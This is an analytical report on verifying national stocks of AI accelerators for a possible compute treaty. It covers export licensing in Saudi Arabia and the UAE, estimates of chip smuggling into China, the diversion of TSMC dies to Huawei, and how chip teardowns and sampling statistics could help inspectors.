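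A more basic problem for a treaty is that a country-level location check is too coarse. Export officials mainly want to know whether a chip has left the country. A certifier also wants to know whether it has moved from a declared data centre to a hidden one, perhaps 20 miles away, and the check would miss that. Servers near each declared site could locate chips more precisely, but an operator could disconnect the hidden chips. The inspectors would then know that some chips had stopped replying and would have to find out why.

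Congress may make some form of checking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is one of three chip bills that legislators want to attach to the annual defence act. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would within a year of enactment require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. This would apply to exports to any foreign country, so it would produce evidence even where BIS doesn't enforce its licence requirement. It would cover chips already abroad only when someone re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country.

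How useful the evidence would be depends on which mechanism the Commerce Department chooses. It could choose location signals or on-site audits, and one mechanism would be enough. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations as another option, but these are only further declarations and would add little for a certifier. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring surprise ones. The objection seems right, because an operator who knows the audit date can bring the missing racks back for the day.

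The chip industry has publicly questioned whether location signals are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

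### A chip balance for Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia is the better worked example because its purchases still need licences and it produces no accelerators. The table shows the balance from November 2025, when Commerce announced its authorisation.

| Term | Public evidence | Usable number |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | No national inventory | Unknown |
| + Nvidia chips for Humain | Up to 35,000 authorised; about 27,000 in the October 2026 plan | Unknown |
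| + AMD chips for Humain | First systems in service | Above zero |
| + Other companies' imports | Amazon data centres due to open in 2026 | Unknown |
| + Domestic production | No advanced fab | 0 |
| − Exports and retired chips | No published figure | Unknown |
| = Should exist | | Unknown |
| Chips found | No published inspection | Unknown |

The 27,000 Nvidia accelerators shouldn't be added to the 35,000 that Commerce authorised, because they may be part of that total. Humain has not said publicly whether they fall under that authorisation or a later one. Their deployment is also only planned, starting in the last quarter of 2026, with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems following in 2027 (EconoTimes, *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA*, 2026). Humain's 600,000 chips and a 500-megawatt data centre that Elon Musk announced for the kingdom are plans too, and neither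 should be counted in a balance until chips arrive.

*AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that AMD's MI355X accelerators are already serving customers there. AMD, Cisco and Humain plan to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027, but a certifier can't work out from a figure in megawatts how many chips to expect. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reports that Amazon's Saudi cloud project is ready to launch this year. Another difficulty is that Amazon designs some of its own accelerators, and if it installs those in its own buildings, there will be a shipping record but no sale.

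If Humain received its full authorisation of 35,000 units and Commerce was counting single accelerators, Humain would hold about 88,000 H100e. If Commerce was counting two-accelerator modules, the figure would be 175,000. The difference is more than twice the 42,000 H100e that Plan A would tolerate in China.

The public can be sure of only one number in Saudi Arabia's chip balance, the zero for production. But a certifier could get the import figures from Nvidia, AMD and Amazon without relying on the Saudi government.

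### When a second supplier arrives

With complete records and a successful audit, a certifier could say that Saudi Arabia still holds, in declared places, the accelerators that companies under US jurisdiction supplied to it. The certifier would need records from every company that ships accelerators into the country, not only Nvidia. *From launch to IPO* (Arab News, 2026) names AMD, Qualcomm, Amazon and Microsoft among Humain's partners. The US government can order all of these companies to produce their records. As long as nobody else sells advanced accelerators, the certifier's statement would cover nearly all of those in the country.

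Huawei leads a campaign, backed by the Chinese government, to sell Chinese AI technology abroad and has explored Malaysia and Egypt as markets, according to *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. The story names no foreign customer and reports no deliveries outside China. Huawei can't yet meet demand at home, where the AI company DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT accelerators at one site, and Huawei recently raised that chip's price by 60 percent. Large exports therefore seem unlikely for now, though that could change as Chinese production grows.

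Even modest exports of Chinese chips would make the ledger unreliable. Suppose Saudi Arabia held 35,000 American accelerators, declared all of them, and secretly bought 10,000 Ascend 950DTs. The American records would match the inspectors' count exactly, yet the country would have about 5,000 H100e of undeclared compute. Better American records would not reveal the purchase, because no American company took part in it.

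One remedy is to keep the second supplier out. According to CEPA, when the Biden administration let Microsoft sell advanced AI technology to the UAE in 2024, one condition was that G42 cut ties with Chinese technology firms. A buyer that wants Nvidia's best chips may well accept such a condition. But it binds only the company that agrees to it, and another company in the same country could still buy from Huawei. A treaty that included China could also hardly require its members to boycott Chinese chips.

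The other remedy is for China to share Huawei's export records as well. The IAEA does something similar with nuclear material, comparing what the exporting state reports with what the importing state reports. With both American and Chinese export records, a certifier could again check Saudi Arabia as a country that imports all its chips. The records would miss a secret sale that the Chinese government approved, because buyer and seller would both leave it out. American intelligence agencies would have strong reason to look for such sales, as Chinese agencies would for secret American ones, but their findings would be much weaker evidence than a supplier's invoice.

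### Licences and treaties

The Gulf arrangements are commercial permissions from one government, and they differ from treaty verification even where the checks look the same. Companies report to BIS, and American law generally keeps licence files confidential. Under a treaty, an inspectorate would hold the records and report its conclusions to all the parties.

At 3.1 kilowatts each, about 1.6 million accelerators could fit in a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi once it is complete. The American and Emirati governments have reserved its capacity largely for American companies. China would want to see evidence of how many chips are there, but under the present system it would have to rely on the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which would be vouching for chips that American companies sold and that other American companies use.

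The licensing rules also depend on the owner's nationality. If G42 becomes an American company in 2027, its legal position will change even if its chips stay where they are. A treaty that limited each country's computing power would need a rule for whether those chips count towards the UAE's total, the American total or both. Otherwise a country could shift computing power above its limit to an ally.

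An American officer can visit a data centre in Abu Dhabi because the UAE wants more chips and agrees to the visit. An inspectorate would also need a right of access that didn't depend on the country wanting more chips, and that covered places where the country says it has none. A licence gives the United States no obvious way to search those places.

The US government is also not bound to keep its own terms. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attributes the July change to the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its support in the war with Iran and its commitment to prevent misuse of American technology. The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to invest in American data centres. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United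 States got in return. BIS relaxed the rules without public consultation, and no other country had a say. Parties to a treaty could not rely on checks that one of them can quickly drop on its own.

After a breach, the United States can refuse further licences, fine the companies involved and blacklist them. The threat is serious for a country that needs new chips every year, but it does not recover the missing ones. Under a treaty, the inspectorate would report the breach to the other parties, who could demand access, suspend their own commitments or impose penalties together. The licensing system and the treaty could share most of their data. If supplier governments required their companies to send serial numbers, delivery addresses and resale records to the inspectorate as well, the licensing paperwork would also serve as treaty evidence at little extra cost.

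## How smuggling defeats import records

A supplier's sales records reliably count a country's chip imports only if the chips stay with the buyers named in the records. In October 2022, the United States began requiring licences to sell advanced accelerators to China, and smugglers responded by buying through companies in other countries. Nvidia may therefore have recorded a sale to Singapore or Malaysia for chips that are running in China.

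### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many accelerators reached China this way by the end of 2025. It draws on a dozen cases from indictments and investigative journalism, leaving out shipments known to have failed. The cases involve about 157,000 accelerators, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90 percent of the computing power. In one, a company in Southeast Asia bought about 141,000 H100e in servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro. In the other, about 111,000 H100e seemed to be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

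The true number could be lower, since courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It is more likely to be higher, because journalists and prosecutors surely missed some smuggling. In simplified form, Epoch AI's correction for both problems is

smuggled chips = alleged diversion × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

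Epoch AI counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then subtracts about 20 percent for inaccurate reports. The midpoints of these assumptions give roughly 150,000 H100 equivalents.

The detection rate is mostly a guess. Epoch AI chose a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing 150,000 by 25 percent gives 600,000 H100e, while 10 percent gives 1.5 million and 80 percent gives about 190,000. Epoch AI's full simulation, which repeatedly draws each uncertain number at random, has a median of 530,000 and a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so nearly all of that range comes from not knowing how much smuggling went undetected.

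Another calculation starts from the dealers inside China. Selling export-controlled chips is legal there, so reporters could find sellers and ask about their business. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It raises the upper limit for April to July 2025, when the United States also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI assumes dealers handle about 82 percent of the trade and scales up the total. The result is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

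Combining the two calculations gives a median of 660,000 H100e and a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's total at the bottom of the range and more than half at the top.

The combined range is narrower than either of the two original ranges because Epoch AI averaged random draws from both. This is reasonable if the errors in the two estimates are independent, but several dealers appear in both sets of cases, and some of the Supermicro servers may too, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider.

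### The earlier CNAS estimate

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had published a much lower number a year earlier. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Grunewald and Fist simulated two smuggling routes. Either shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers in third countries, or smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad that buys in bulk and sends some of its chips on to China. Grunewald and Fist also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers consider that figure unreliable.

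The two estimates differ mostly because they cover different periods. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI's median is 169,000 chips, fairly close to the CNAS figure. The gap is wider in computing power (159,000 H100e against 103,000) because Epoch AI assumes that fewer of the chips were A100s, the generation before the H100. It attributes another 480,000 H100e to 2025, when smugglers moved more chips and about half of them were the much faster Blackwells. Epoch AI could also use the Supermicro indictment, which prosecutors filed after CNAS published.

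The agreement on 2024 is weaker evidence than it looks because Epoch AI took much of its dealer calculation from CNAS, including the number of dealers and how much each sells.

### How the checks failed

Exporters are supposed to find out who will use their chips, and they rely heavily on what the buyer tells them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the defendants in the Supermicro case helped prepare false records naming the Southeast Asian company as the end user. That company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

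A rough check on electricity might have raised doubts. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) identifies the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok firm, and notes that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

The site visits in the Supermicro case also failed to detect the smuggling, if the allegations are true. The manufacturer audited the buyer's warehouse in August 2025, but the real servers had already gone to China and the defendants had put non-working replicas in their place. They later used some of the replicas to prepare for a Commerce Department inspection. The rack audit described earlier for Saudi Arabia would have the same weakness if inspectors only read serial numbers off labels. They would also need to switch on a random sample of servers and verify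 each chip's identity electronically.

Nvidia noticed a gap when it audited Megaspeed, finding about 86,000 of the at least 136,000 Nvidia chips that the company had reportedly imported by November 2025. Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. A certifier could hardly accept such a vague assurance from a supplier, and would want the serial number and location of each of the roughly 50,000 chips that the audit did not find.

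Resale creates another gap. McGuire (2026) notes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025. To follow such chips, a certifier would need the records of server makers and resellers as well as Nvidia's.

Customs data can reveal some of what companies leave out. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price of the Supermicro servers, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. China's figure may be more complete because the importers were breaking American law and had less reason to hide the goods from Chinese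 customs. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) also used Chinese government records to trace restricted Nvidia chips, including some that universities acquired. Under a treaty that limited China's chips, importers might be less open with their own government, or the government might not be open with inspectors.

### New charges and Nvidia's admission

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors announced charges against another defendant in the Supermicro case, Shuwei Shao. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao used front companies to order servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China. Epoch AI had counted Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases, so its total for known cases is too high if some of the same chips are in both. The courts may not settle this soon. The Korea Times' *US indicts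 three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that only one of the three people charged in the new indictment is awaiting trial and the other two are at large.

Other allegations would raise the total. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a technology company owner in California. Grunewald cites a much larger claim, from two people who know the former Megaspeed executive Alice Huang, that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That is more chips than in all of Epoch AI's cases, though nobody outside the investigation knows how much these shipments overlap with those cases.

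Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes the company as calling it "a drop in the bucket". Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provide 3 percent of the world's computing power, but they make up a third of China's, which is the share that matters to a certifier there.

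Huang's position changed in December 2026. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that Huang conceded during 11 hours of questioning by House lawmakers that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Two days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement of the smuggling.

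In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and added that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed but, according to McGuire, got only evasive answers. McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to establish how many chips went to which data centres. A certifier would need the same count for each data centre, which evidently does not exist yet.

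### The error compared with the thresholds

China could choose to declare its smuggled chips under a future agreement, but inspectors would struggle to check the declaration. Suppose China declared 400,000 H100e of smuggled accelerators. Both that total and 1 million are plausible by Epoch AI's estimate, and suppliers' records would not show inspectors whether another 600,000 H100e were missing from the declaration.

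The table compares this uncertainty with the thresholds discussed earlier. The last column assumes that smuggling continues at Epoch AI's estimated rate for 2025, about 1,300 H100e a day.

| Hidden stock to rule out | Width of Epoch AI's range, as a multiple of it | Share of 660,000 smuggled H100e inspectors must find | Time for smugglers to bring in that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 H100e (from MIRI's training limit) | 4,100 | 99.95% | 6 hours |
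| 5,000 H100e ("thousands" of chips) | 260 | 99.2% | 4 days |
| 42,000 H100e (1.5 percent of China's estimated stock) | 31 | 94% | 1 month |
| 100,000 H100e ("hundreds of thousands") | 13 | 85% | 2.5 months |

Even the loosest threshold would require inspectors to find 85 percent of the smuggled computing power, but Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators and journalists have detected 25 percent.

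These figures apply to China, which American law bars from buying the best chips. Saudi Arabia can buy them with a licence, so it has less reason to smuggle. That could change if a treaty capped how many chips the country may own.

### What a treaty would add

Export controls are in some ways an unfair test of import records. The United States has been trying, with few staff, to keep chips out of China while China's government wants them in. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million from just three reported cases, more than double BIS's annual spending on export enforcement. Under a treaty, China would have to declare its chips and make its companies do the same. Many of those companies bought smuggled chips for ordinary commercial work and would probably declare them if they could keep them without punishment. Inspectors could then concentrate on chips that the state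 itself was hiding, which would be fewer but harder to find.

The countries that chips pass through could help too. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that he had formed a task force to tighten the rules, according to Fortune (2025). Since November 2026, American rules have also required licences for AI chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. CNAS proposes that companies also notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of owner. If those notices included serial numbers, they would be close to the ledger a certifier needs.

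Electronic identifiers would make replica servers much less useful, because a replica has no working chip to answer a challenge. Nvidia has deployed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but its location software appears to work only on Blackwell-class chips. Epoch AI assumes that nearly all the chips smuggled in 2024 and about half of those smuggled in 2025 were older.

If a treaty had enough members, inspectors could also compare ledgers across countries. A foreign chip that enters China unrecorded must be missing from somewhere else, as 50,000 seemed to be from Megaspeed's data centres. If inspectors counted the chips in every other country and subtracted them from the suppliers' total sales, the remainder would be an upper limit on the number of foreign chips in China. The count would have to be very accurate, because an error of 1 percent in the world's roughly 20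 million leading AI chips is 200,000 chips. That is much better than Epoch AI's range but still too many for any of the thresholds in the table.

This method works only for chips with a foreign seller. So if inspectors found an unrecorded accelerator in China, they would need to know who made it before they could tell which part of the chip balance was wrong.

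## Finding out who made a chip by taking it apart

An inspector who finds an unrecorded accelerator in China cannot tell who made its logic dies from the name on its lid. Huawei sells the Ascend line under its own brand, but both TSMC and SMIC have made the logic dies inside. If TSMC made the die, the chip should have been recorded in the chip balance under imports or opening stock. If SMIC made it, the chip should have been recorded under domestic production. A laboratory can usually identify the maker with a teardown, in which it takes the chip apart and compares its structure with that of chips from known makers.

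### From package to process

Chip companies pay for teardowns to study their rivals. TechInsights, based in Ottawa, has led the business for decades, and the research firm SemiAnalysis recently built a competing laboratory in Oregon. The laboratory's first public report, *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), covers the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor, in enough detail to show the method.

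Technicians first X-ray the package to see how many dies it contains and how they are stacked, then remove the layers one at a time. In the Kirin 9030, the memory comes off first because it sits on top of the processor, whereas in an accelerator the memory stacks sit beside the logic dies.

Memory is the easier part to identify because its makers mark it. One version of the Kirin 9030 contained dies with Samsung's mark and a part number that matches a product on sale since 2022. Samples of a more expensive version contained memory from both Samsung and CXMT, the Chinese memory company. Anyone can print a false label on a package, but the laboratory also measured the CXMT dies by X-ray and found that their capacity per square millimetre fitted a known CXMT process. The CXMT package also had a date code, week 45 of 2025. Date codes could be very useful to a certifier, because a chip packaged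 in November 2025 cannot belong to a stock that a country says it built up in 2024.

Markings on a logic die are less helpful, since they tend to identify the designer rather than the fab. The laboratory instead photographs the whole die, showing the layout of its processor cores and on-chip memory, and compares the photograph with earlier ones. Engineers have to redo a chip's layout for each fab's process, so TSMC and SMIC versions of the same accelerator should differ visibly. Once a laboratory has fully analysed one of each, a photograph may be enough to tell which fab made the others.

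To identify an unfamiliar process, the laboratory cuts slices thin enough for electrons to pass through and views them under an electron microscope. SemiAnalysis cut the Kirin 9030 in two perpendicular directions because each cut shows only every other layer of wiring. Some of the images cover only 321 nanometres, about 1/250 the width of a human hair, and it is easy to miss the target. One cut meant for the graphics processor showed a baffling pattern of transistors, and a chemical analysis revealed that it had landed on a neighbouring block of memory.

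The laboratory then measures distances that repeat across the die. Each manufacturing process has its own set of these distances, particularly in the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring. SemiAnalysis compared the Kirin 9030 with SMIC's previous process, N+2, and with a cheap phone processor made on TSMC's N6 process, which has a similar density.

| Distance, in nanometres | Kirin 9030 | SMIC N+2 | TSMC N6 |
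|---|---|---|---|
| Between transistor gates | 57 | 63 | 57 |
| Height of a row of logic cells | 228 | 252 | 240 |
| Between wires in the lowest layer | 32.5 | 40 | 40 |
| Between wires in the next layer up | 38 | 42 | 57 |
| Between wires in the fourth layer | 44 | 44 | 40 |

The Kirin 9030's wiring distinguishes it from a TSMC chip, though the spacing of its gates would not. In the second layer, both SMIC processes have three wires for every two gates, while TSMC's has one wire per gate. The Kirin 9030 looks like a tighter version of N+2, as a chip made with SMIC's third-generation process, N+3, should. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) had reached the same conclusion from separate measurements six months earlier. SMIC publishes no description of N+3, so both laboratories had to identify it by its similarity to older chips. A chip from a secret fab with an entirely new process would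 not match anything in a laboratory's records, though the laboratory could probably still rule out TSMC.

The measurements come from a few cuts, and STEEL Team and colleagues treat the absolute numbers as approximate. In the TSMC chip, they measured one spacing at 43 nanometres where they expected about 40. An error of that size hardly matters when the alternatives are 38 and 57 nanometres, but it could make it hard to distinguish two versions of the same company's process.

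One package can also contain dies from different fabs. TrendForce's *Huawei’s 5nm Kunpeng 930 Leak Raises Big Question* (2025) describes an amateur teardown of a Huawei server processor, posted on social media. The teardown suggested that the package held computing dies from TSMC's 5-nanometre process and a die from an older SMIC process, although Huawei had supposedly lost access to TSMC five years earlier. The post is weak evidence, but a certifier would want to examine every die in a package before deciding where the chip came from.

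### TSMC's dies in Huawei's accelerators

Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers until US export controls ended the relationship in late 2020. In October 2024, TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, then Huawei's main accelerator, and found a logic die that TSMC had made.

According to a 2026 letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, the Chinese chip designer Sophgo ordered about $500 million of wafers from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 as if they were for its own products, and diverted them to Huawei. When the story broke, TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. Its customer records would have supported that, because the orders were in Sophgo's name. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and has since cut ties with other companies over similar concerns.

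Outsiders disagree about how many dies Huawei received. The Center for Strategic and International Studies puts the number at over 2 million in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, while SemiAnalysis puts it at more than 2.9 million in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). The 910B uses one of these dies and its successor, the 910C, uses two, so the 900,000 dies between the estimates could make 450,000 more 910Cs. Each 910C provides about 0.8 H100e of compute, so the gap is up to 360,000 H100e, more than eight times the hidden stock that Plan A would tolerate in China.

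The value of the orders doesn't show which estimate is right. If TSMC charged $10,000 a wafer, a plausible price for this kind of process, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers. Each wafer has room for about 80 dies of the Ascend's size, or 4 million in all. The CSIS figure would then mean that half of the dies worked, and the SemiAnalysis figure would mean that 72 percent did. Neither is absurd. The $500 million is also a SemiAnalysis estimate, which the committee cites. TSMC could narrow the range considerably by publishing how many wafers it shipped to Sophgo.

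Huawei could not use all the dies at once, so it stored the rest in a die bank. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. They also estimate that production would have been much lower without TSMC's dies. Teardowns could test their September 2025 forecast that the die bank would run out within nine months. A TSMC die in an Ascend packaged in late 2026 would suggest that the bank was larger than they thought, that Huawei used it more slowly, or that Huawei had found a new way to order from TSMC.

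TechInsights obtained a Huawei 910C in the summer of 2025 and had finished its first analyses by late August (TechInsights, 2025). In October it announced the results for several samples. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TSMC had made the logic dies and that the high-bandwidth memory was an older type from Samsung and SK Hynix. Both memory companies replied that they had stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 export controls, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*.

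That reply is consistent with the teardown. Patel and colleagues say Samsung sold memory to other Chinese customers, who passed it on to Huawei. A teardown can show that Samsung made a memory stack, but not who bought it from Samsung or how many companies owned it afterwards.

### Penalties and a new rule for foundries

US enforcement against TSMC has been slow. In December 2025, the House Select Committee on China (2025) praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable" for nearly three million chips. Eight months later, the committee's chairman still called a $1 billion penalty "potential".

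BIS was quicker to change the rules. Before 2025, a fab relied heavily on its customers to say what their chips could do. Under the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which the Federal Register (2025) published that January, a fab must now presume that any advanced logic chip it exports is a restricted AI chip, unless it can show otherwise. "Advanced" means made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a finer one, which includes many ordinary products.

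According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a fab can overcome the presumption in three ways. It can get a statement of the chip's performance from a designer that BIS has approved or authorised, package the chip and vouch for it itself, or have a BIS-approved packaging company do both. The two packaging routes have a transistor limit of 30 to 40 billion, depending on the export date and whether the package contains high-bandwidth memory.

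Counting transistors would probably have caught Sophgo's order. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC also made on a 7-nanometre process, has about 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At the same density, an Ascend die of 665 square millimetres would have about 43 billion, too many for an honest packager to clear it. Sophgo could not have vouched for the die either, because BIS does not accept designers with headquarters in China. Fabs must also vet newer customers and send BIS regular reports on them. Designers originally had until April 2026 to apply for approval, but BIS (2026) extended the deadline to the end of December.

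Lawyers and politicians then argued for more than a year about whether the rule had any force. In a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that the rule defines which chips fabs should treat as restricted but does not itself require a licence. The licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Trump administration stopped enforcing in May 2025. Warren argued that a front company in Singapore or Malaysia could therefore order chips from TSMC much as Sophgo had. The House committee's chairman also wanted BIS to clarify the law, but believed that TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule.

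BIS responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule that also extended licensing to Singapore and Malaysia. The rule formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Framework and gave fabs fewer ways to clear chips from certain designers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the ways that remain depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based. The rule is stricter than the one Sophgo evaded, but it still relies on the fab identifying the parent company.

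### What TSMC's books could and couldn't tell an inspector

The Huawei case is partly good news for a certifier. The 910C would normally be called a Chinese accelerator, but foreign records cover much of its supply. If TSMC gave inspectors its records, they would have an independent upper limit on how many Ascends Huawei could have built from TSMC dies. They could then check this part of China's stock almost as they would check an importer's, even though China has its own fabs.

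An inspector who asked TSMC in early 2024 how many dies it was making for Huawei would have been told none. TSMC's records had the right number of wafers but listed the wrong customer, and the error lasted through orders in two calendar years. It was discovered because a laboratory in Canada obtained an accelerator. By then, Huawei had enough dies for at least another year of production.

A treaty inspectorate should therefore ask fabs about all the large, advanced dies they ship, whatever the customer calls them, and then find out who has the chips. It could also ask each fab to deposit a reference sample of every such design. A laboratory that opened an unrecorded accelerator could then look for a match among the samples, and inspectors could compare a new customer's design with known accelerators before the fab had shipped millions of copies. Chip designers would resist handing over samples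 of unreleased products, so the inspectorate would need to store them securely and perhaps examine them only when it had found a suspicious chip.

### How many chips to take apart

According to the House committee, the October 2025 teardown suggested that Huawei's flagship chip "was not made in China". Several samples cannot support a claim about the whole product line. Patel and colleagues include dies from both TSMC and SMIC in their production figures, and a few chips could easily all have come from the larger source.

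The statistics are simple if the sample is random. Suppose a share *d* of the accelerators contain domestic dies. The chance that *n* randomly chosen ones all contain foreign dies is (1 − *d*)^*n*. The largest domestic share that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

*d* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than about ten chips, this is close to 3 ÷ *n*.

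Suppose China declares that all 653,000 of the 910Cs in SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2025 used TSMC dies. If some of them really used SMIC dies, an equal number of TSMC dies may be left over, and Huawei could have put those into undeclared accelerators. The table shows how much of this substitution is still possible after inspectors take apart *n* chips and find only TSMC dies.

| Chips taken apart, all with TSMC dies | Largest plausible domestic share | 910Cs | H100e |
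|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 620,000 | 496,000 |
| 3 | 63% | 412,000 | 330,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 169,000 | 135,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 62,000 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 19,000 | 15,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 6,500 | 5,200 |

Ruling out 42,000 hidden H100e, the figure from Plan A, would require examining 36 chips. Ruling out 5,000 would require about 310, and ruling out 320, the figure derived from MIRI's training limit, would require about 4,900. Each examination destroys or at least disables an expensive accelerator, so the larger samples are affordable only if a photograph of the die is enough for most chips.

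The chips that laboratories buy are not a random sample. They come from whichever owners are willing to sell, and ten accelerators from one server probably come from the same few production batches, so a laboratory may learn little more from them than from one. Huawei could also send chips with SMIC dies to the government or the army and the rest to commercial customers, whose hardware is more likely to reach a dealer. The mix also changes over time, so a laboratory can learn little from a 910C bought in mid-2025 about one that Huawei built six months later, after using up more of the die bank.

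Political pressure makes it harder to buy chips to take apart. China put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list in October 2025, according to Particle.news' *TechInsights Ties Huawei's Kirin 9030 to SMIC's N+3 Process*. The firm still analysed a new Huawei phone two months later, but phones are sold in shops, while most accelerators go straight into data centres.

Under a treaty, inspectors could choose serial numbers at random from the declared stock and take those chips away. The formula would then be valid for declared chips. Hidden accelerators aren't on the list, so they can't be selected. The sample can therefore expose a false account of where the declared chips came from, but it can't directly reveal how many hidden accelerators exist.

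### As production moves to China

Foreign dies will become rarer as the stock of TSMC dies runs out. A teardown of the Ascend 950 should show how far Huawei has got in replacing them, but as of December 2026 no laboratory appears to have published one. SemiAnalysis has promised future teardowns of Ascend chips.

The best public evidence on SMIC's newest process, N+3, therefore comes from phones, and it only partly applies to accelerators. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) says SMIC can make a good phone processor on N+3 but predicts that the yield will be too low for data-centre chips, which are much larger. The Kirin 9030 phone processor is about 140 square millimetres, roughly a third of the size of one logic die in the Ascend 950 accelerator. Finding N+3 in a commercial accelerator would be evidence against that prediction, though one working chip would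 not show how many defective ones SMIC had thrown away.

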